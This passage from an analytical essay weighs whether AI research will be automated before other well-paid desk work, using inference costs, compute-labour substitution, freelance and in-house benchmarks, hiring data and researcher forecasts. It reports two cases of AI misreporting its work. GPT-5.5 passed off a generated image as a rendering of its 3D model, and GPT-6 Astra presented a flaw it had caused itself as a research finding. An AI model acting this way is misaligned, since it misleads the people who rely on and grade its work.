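So far OpenAI has mostly bought this inference in addition to human labour. The researcher still draws her salary, so she and her agents together cost $4,950 a day instead of $4,350. The extra spending is recent, and the investor Tunguz points out that the median researcher used only $14 of inference a day in late March.

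The cost of an agent's eight-hour day is a better comparison with a researcher's pay than the total cost of the agents a researcher uses. OpenAI's figures allow a rough minimum estimate. If the top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 of agent time a day and the next 40% use at least $600, the average per researcher is at least $940 (0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600). Agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, so eight hours of agent time cost at least $300 at API prices. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study cost less, at $22 an hour or $176 for eight hours, including the computing for their experiments.

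These amounts are close to the daily cost of a $60,000-a-year worker and far below that of a $250,000-a-year programmer. At today's prices, pay therefore gives companies more reason to automate AI research than clerical work, but hardly more than other well-paid desk work, where agents are already cheap enough. The main obstacle there is that eight hours of an agent's work can't yet replace eight hours of a skilled person's.

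### API prices and the lab's own costs

A lab's own cost per token may be well below the API price, which also has to help pay for research, sales and profit. Outsiders can only estimate the difference. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's published rates don't show what it pays internally. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates revenues and costs for GPT-5 from reported details, leaks and Sam Altman's remarks. If running a model cost half the API price, the median researcher's $600 would really cost the lab $300, or 7% of the $1 million researcher's pay.

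However, the true cost is higher if the lab could have sold the tokens instead, and Anthropic seems to be short of chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of short-term computing contracts turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss in the third. For a company paying this much to rent chips, the API price may be a fair estimate of the cost.

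### Agents and experiments on the same chips

An AI system that does accounting needs compute only for inference, while one that does AI research also needs it for experiments. A lab can use many of the same chips for either purpose. At about $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the rental price DeepSeek assumed, a researcher who keeps 100 GPUs busy around the clock uses $4,800 of experiment compute a day. That is eight times the cost of the median researcher's inference and more than her illustrative daily pay.

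Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat inference and experiments as separate inputs to research. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training of released models. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it was at most 1% at the start. Cunningham and colleagues think inference spending is probably still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments, but they found no published data on it.

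A lab that wants the most research for its money will move chips from experiments to agents until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. At that point, an input's share of research spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab uses 1% more of that input. If inference accounted for 5% of research spending, 10% more of it would add only about 0.5% to research effort. The 100-fold growth suggests that OpenAI came to value its agents far more, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI values them relative to experiments.

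### How well labour can replace experiments

With more researchers, human or artificial, a lab can design its experiments better and discard more bad ideas before using any chips. But it still has to test the ideas that remain. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. In this case, *σ* is the percentage by which a lab increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula:

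*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*F* is research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour and *γ* is the weight on compute. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*). Redwood Research's formula for the pace of AI R&D has this form, with an exponent of 0.55 on researchers' speed.

The next table shows how much research effort grows when a lab adds labour but no experiment compute, with *γ* = 0.5.

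| *σ* | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 1.4× | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2.58 | 1.5× | 4.6× | 330× |

If *σ* is 0.5, even an unlimited number of artificial researchers could at most double the lab's research effort, so the lab would soon stop paying for more of them. If *σ* is 2.58, the lab would keep benefiting from more artificial researchers even when it already had huge numbers of them.

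Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They got *σ* = 2.58. At that value, doubling wages relative to compute prices would lead a lab to use six times as much compute per researcher.

Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of a frontier model. The resulting estimate was *σ* = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

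The two results differ because computing became cheaper while frontier models became much larger. As the price of compute fell, labs used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But if the price of a GPU-hour halves and a frontier run needs ten times as many GPU-hours, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. If labs still run as many of these experiments per researcher, the experiments look indispensable.

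The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute most labs spent on research, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that research used nine times the compute of the final training runs, though the two sources may define the categories differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't change the estimate of *σ* if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the ratio shifted over the years, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could then be badly wrong. They also took many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

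Whitfill and Wu later wrote a paper with Cunningham, in which they call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, or more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The managers' answers might not help much, because doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.3 when *σ* is 0.5 and by 1.5 when it is 2.58, and a manager could hardly tell the difference. The gap becomes large only at ten or a thousand times the labour.

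All these estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour, but leaves out the compute used for experiments. It assumes that research tasks are complements, so a lab can't make up for neglecting one task by doing more of another. If so, the tasks that only people can do become more valuable as AI speeds up the rest. This could help explain why labs compete so hard for researchers while giving more work to agents.

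If AI research can't be done without experiments, the high pay of AI researchers is a weaker reason to automate their work first. A lab that replaced a $1 million researcher with a thousand artificial ones would soon run out of chips for their experiments. If a law firm had enough clients for a thousand artificial lawyers, it would need chips only to run them.

### Falling prices and other well-paid jobs

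When computing gets cheaper quickly, the gap between when AI becomes affordable for high-paid jobs and for lower-paid ones also shrinks. Suppose an AI worker starts out too expensive for any job, and its price then falls by a factor *f* each year. If one job costs *w*₁ a year and another costs a smaller amount, *w*₂, the AI worker becomes affordable for the second job ln(*w*₁/*w*₂) / ln(*f*) years after the first. The table shows this delay for other jobs, counted from when AI becomes affordable for the $1 million researcher's job.

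| Yearly cost of the other worker | Price halves each year | Price falls to a third | Price falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $571,000 | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| $250,000 | 2 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| $60,000 | 4 years | 2.6 years | 15 months |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. The price of inference needn't fall at the same rate, but a single improvement can lower it substantially. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reports one such improvement. About four such halvings would take the price from the $1 million researcher's pay to the $60,000 worker's.

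Labs can offset some of this by using more tokens per task, as OpenAI's researchers may have done when their spending rose more than 40-fold in under five months. The first AI able to do a researcher's whole job might be a very large model that works on each problem for days. A high starting price would make the order of adoption follow pay more closely, at least for a while. If it costs less than $261 a day from the start, pay will make no difference to the order among the jobs in the table.

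Researchers aren't the only people who earn this much. Partners at large law firms and senior investment bankers can make more than $1 million a year, and they do much of their work at a desk. Radiologists, who are also well paid, read scans at a desk. Surgeons are well paid too, but an AI system would need a robot to perform surgery. If only pay and the price of computing mattered, companies would want to automate banking and law about as early as AI research. If AI research is automated first, it must be for another reason, such as its automatic feedback or labs' freedom to use their own models.

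### Wages and the value of speed

Even at these salaries, employees are a fairly small part of a frontier lab's costs. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times its spending on employees. Replacing its entire staff for free would have saved Anthropic $1.7 billion, about a third of what it spent on short-term computing.

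The comparison makes researchers look cheaper than they are, because much of the computing serves customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. Still, the money saved by replacing researchers would rent few GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million rents about 57 GPUs for a year, so the pay of 100 researchers earning $1 million each would rent about 5,700. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 GPUs.

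Finishing research sooner may be worth more to a lab than the wages it saves. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month. If a better model raised that by 10%, releasing it a month earlier would bring in an extra $570 million, about as much as Anthropic pays all its employees in a month. The 10% is hypothetical, and revenue isn't profit, but the example shows why a lab might pay for both a researcher and her agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it would lose to its rivals. That is a reason to automate research quickly even if doing so saves nothing on pay.

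High salaries are better evidence of how much labs value research than of how much they would save by automating it. A lab that offers $1 million a year must expect the researcher to be worth at least that, and an AI system that could do the same work would be worth as much. Employers in other industries could often save a larger share of their costs through automation. An accounting firm that spends 70% of its budget on wages could cut its costs by 35% if AI halved its wage bill. Halving Anthropic's wage bill would cut its combined spending on staff and computing by only about 7%.

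## Which work has been automated first, and what experts expected

If there are strong reasons to expect AI R&D to be automated before other work, AI should by now have advanced further in it than in other desk work. Hardly any tests measure both in the same way, but AI has improved very quickly on separate tests of other digital work.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. They include animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept that work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

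The middle two results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| When | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

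The first agents often failed in basic ways. About 36% of their deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or empty files. One agent made an 8-second video for a client who asked for 8 minutes. Manus succeeded mostly on low-paying projects, so it earned only 1.2% of the total fees.

Some of the later improvement came from a better set-up. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work. The set-up is less likely to explain the most recent jump, because Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the same comparison.

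FrontierCode 2.0 makes a useful comparison, because it grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, much as the Remote Labor Index grades work on whether a client would. These are Anthropic's figures for both:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |

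The first three models did about twice as well at coding as at freelance work, while Fable 5.2 did nearly equally well at both. The size of the gap depends on how hard each benchmark's tasks are, so it doesn't measure how far ahead coding is. But the gap has shrunk for one model, which suggests that coding's lead over other digital work may not last long.

Freelance projects are harder to compare with research tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October, while GPT-6 Astra completed 21% of the freelance projects. Agents seem to be further ahead in research, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate and presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail. The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often on freelance projects that took people a long time as on short ones, so adjusting for length doesn't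 help, and time horizons aren't a useful measure for this kind of work.

The result also depends heavily on the benchmark. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations, gives a much higher estimate of AI's ability at office work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval by February. The same model completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Those projects are whole commissions, but they exclude work that involves a team or talking to the client, which would probably be harder for agents, and back-end programming, which would probably be easier.

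The rapid progress on these projects is some evidence against the argument that AI improves fastest where a program can check the work, because nobody has a reliable automatic grader for them. The Center for AI Safety built a grader from a frontier model and tuned it to match human judgements of earlier agents, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own 3D model, which was malformed. A grader has to open the 3D model in the right software to detect this.

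But the same grader ranked the agents in nearly the right order. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing attempts, so a grader whose scores are far too high may still be useful for training if it usually scores the better attempt higher. Anthropic hasn't explained how Fable 5.2 improved so much, so it is hard to know whether this kind of feedback was responsible.

The human grades also have a weakness. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly all the work fails. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. Scores around 40% are a harder test of the graders because they would agree less often by chance.

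### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested AI on the work of its own staff, which includes research, programming, writing and design. In February 2026 a senior researcher, Anson Ho, tried to get agents to do three of his tasks. All three attempts failed, and he forecast when an agent would succeed at each:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for a complex economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
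| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho expected AI to be able to build the website before it could move the article, although the website would take a person several days and moving the article takes him about two hours. He expected writing the article to be the last of the three tasks AI could manage, though he found it easier than building the website would be. One of his reasons is that good writing is hard to score. Another is that software jobs pay roughly nine times as much in total as writing jobs. By his figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software jobs at a median of $133,000 and 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000.

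Epoch AI then expanded the test. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An employee would have had to revise or redo the work on every task. Hong repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and still no model met the standard.

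This test is designed partly so that no model passes it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers remove the easiest tasks as soon as a model can do them, a score below 100% doesn't mean that nothing has been automated.

The models failed at both research and office work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, included far too much information. In general, the models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgement. Whether a task is well defined therefore seems to matter more than whether it belongs to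 a researcher or a designer. That would make the parts of AI research with a fixed score easier to automate, along with other well-defined work such as bookkeeping.

### Jobs and hiring

Employment data instead measure whether employers need fewer people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement" because the gap is mainly among the young. In an earlier version of the study, young software developers and customer service workers were among those affected.

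AI may not be the whole cause of the fall in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found that it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Banque de France did find that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no clear fall in total employment.

In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, more than a third of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI, though people who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, equivalent to the work of 700 people. A year later it was recruiting people for customer service again, so the announcement was a poor guide to how much of the job AI could do.

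AI labs are still competing for researchers with higher pay and more visa applications. Translation would be well ahead of AI research if we measured automation only by whether people are losing work. But employment can rise while software takes over some tasks, as in radiology, and demand for AI research has grown enormously. National statistics don't help much here because frontier labs employ too few people to show up in them.

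Hiring at the labs is good evidence that AI research has not been fully automated. A company would have little reason to pay so much for researchers if its AI systems could do every part of their job as cheaply. The hiring is still compatible with AI doing a large share of the tasks.

### Mathematics as a counterexample

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in theoretical computer science about how long it takes to solve a standard logic problem. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

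AI hasn't produced anything in AI research comparable to its results in mathematics. The agents in InnovationEval couldn't match a training method that humans had recently developed. AI therefore seems to be better at the hardest intellectual task in mathematics than at the hardest one in AI research.

The companies didn't plan it this way, since OpenAI gives mathematics a lower priority than recursive self-improvement. Yet Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software engineering index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems.

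This strongly supports automatic feedback as a cause, and also supports the idea that experiments slow AI research. A model working on a proof needs inference compute but no training runs, so a lab can try thousands of approaches without waiting weeks for each result.

The reasons based on the labs' interests look weaker. If private data, inside expertise, high pay or a competitive edge largely determined the order of automation, AI research should have come before pure mathematics. Those reasons may still affect the order among jobs with similar feedback. Progress in mathematics may also have been partly a by-product of the labs' main work, if it came from training designed to improve models' general reasoning.

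The results are still a long way from automating the job of a mathematician. A mathematician had already judged the Riemann hypothesis worth solving and stated it exactly, 167 years earlier. Mathematicians also invent definitions, decide which questions matter, teach, and explain proofs to one another. When Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had checked, simplified and clarified the result.

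Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, makes a similar distinction for work in general. He thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. This protects AI researchers less than teachers or managers, because an unusually large share of AI research happens on a computer. Researchers still have to choose which problems to work on, and that choice is a larger part of AI research than it was of proving a conjecture from 1859.

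### What AI researchers expected

The AI researcher Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest surveys on the subject. In 2016 they asked 352 researchers when AI would have an even chance of reaching various milestones. The combined answers were 2024 for translation, 2026 for high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgery. The respondents expected AI to take over their own job later than the other three they were asked about (truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon).

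Many researchers now expect nearly the opposite order. The respondents may have overestimated the difficulty of the work they knew best. They also answered before language models could program, when many would have thought truck driving was nearly solved. Their forecast for essays was several years too late.

The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but that it could fully automate every occupation only after about 120 years. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the corresponding dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be much closer together. People seem to imagine something harder when they think about a whole job, or they notice parts of it that they forget when they think about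 tasks.

AI research can look close to automation or decades away from it, depending on whether a survey question covers one part of the work or the whole occupation. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. Agents were already doing this in PostTrainBench in March 2026.

The 2023 respondents were badly wrong about mathematics. They didn't expect AI to have an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis until around the middle of the century.

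The eight researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 mostly expected the automation of AI research over the next few years to be in coding and debugging, ahead of choosing hypotheses and planning, and so far it has been. They disagreed about how far automation would go.

In May 2026, Clark put the chance that a frontier model would train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. If the 30% means by the end of 2027, the chance of its happening in 2028, if it hasn't happened before, is (60 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 43%. He expected a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two. He thought that if no frontier model had trained its own successor by the end of 2028, that would reveal a fundamental flaw in current methods.

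Clark gave a higher figure for 2028 than for 2027 because he thought AI research needed some creativity that models hadn't yet clearly shown. His best examples at the time were modest. In one project, a Gemini model attempted about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the team found 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting. The results of October and November are far more impressive. But Clark also warned that mathematics and computer science might be exceptions, and the agents' failure to invent a good training method suggests he may have been right.

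His forecast also gives little information about which jobs AI will automate first. Someone who accepts the 60% could still expect AI to automate accounting in either 2027 or 2035. To forecast the order, people would have to estimate when AI will automate several jobs, using the same standard for each, as Grace's respondents did in 2016.

Forecasters may continue to disagree even with more evidence. Toner, Beers and colleagues found in January 2026 that the experts at their workshop disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks most of the job is engineering can see METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic as a sign that full automation is near, while someone who thinks human judgement will become the bottleneck can accept the same estimate and expect the acceleration to level off.
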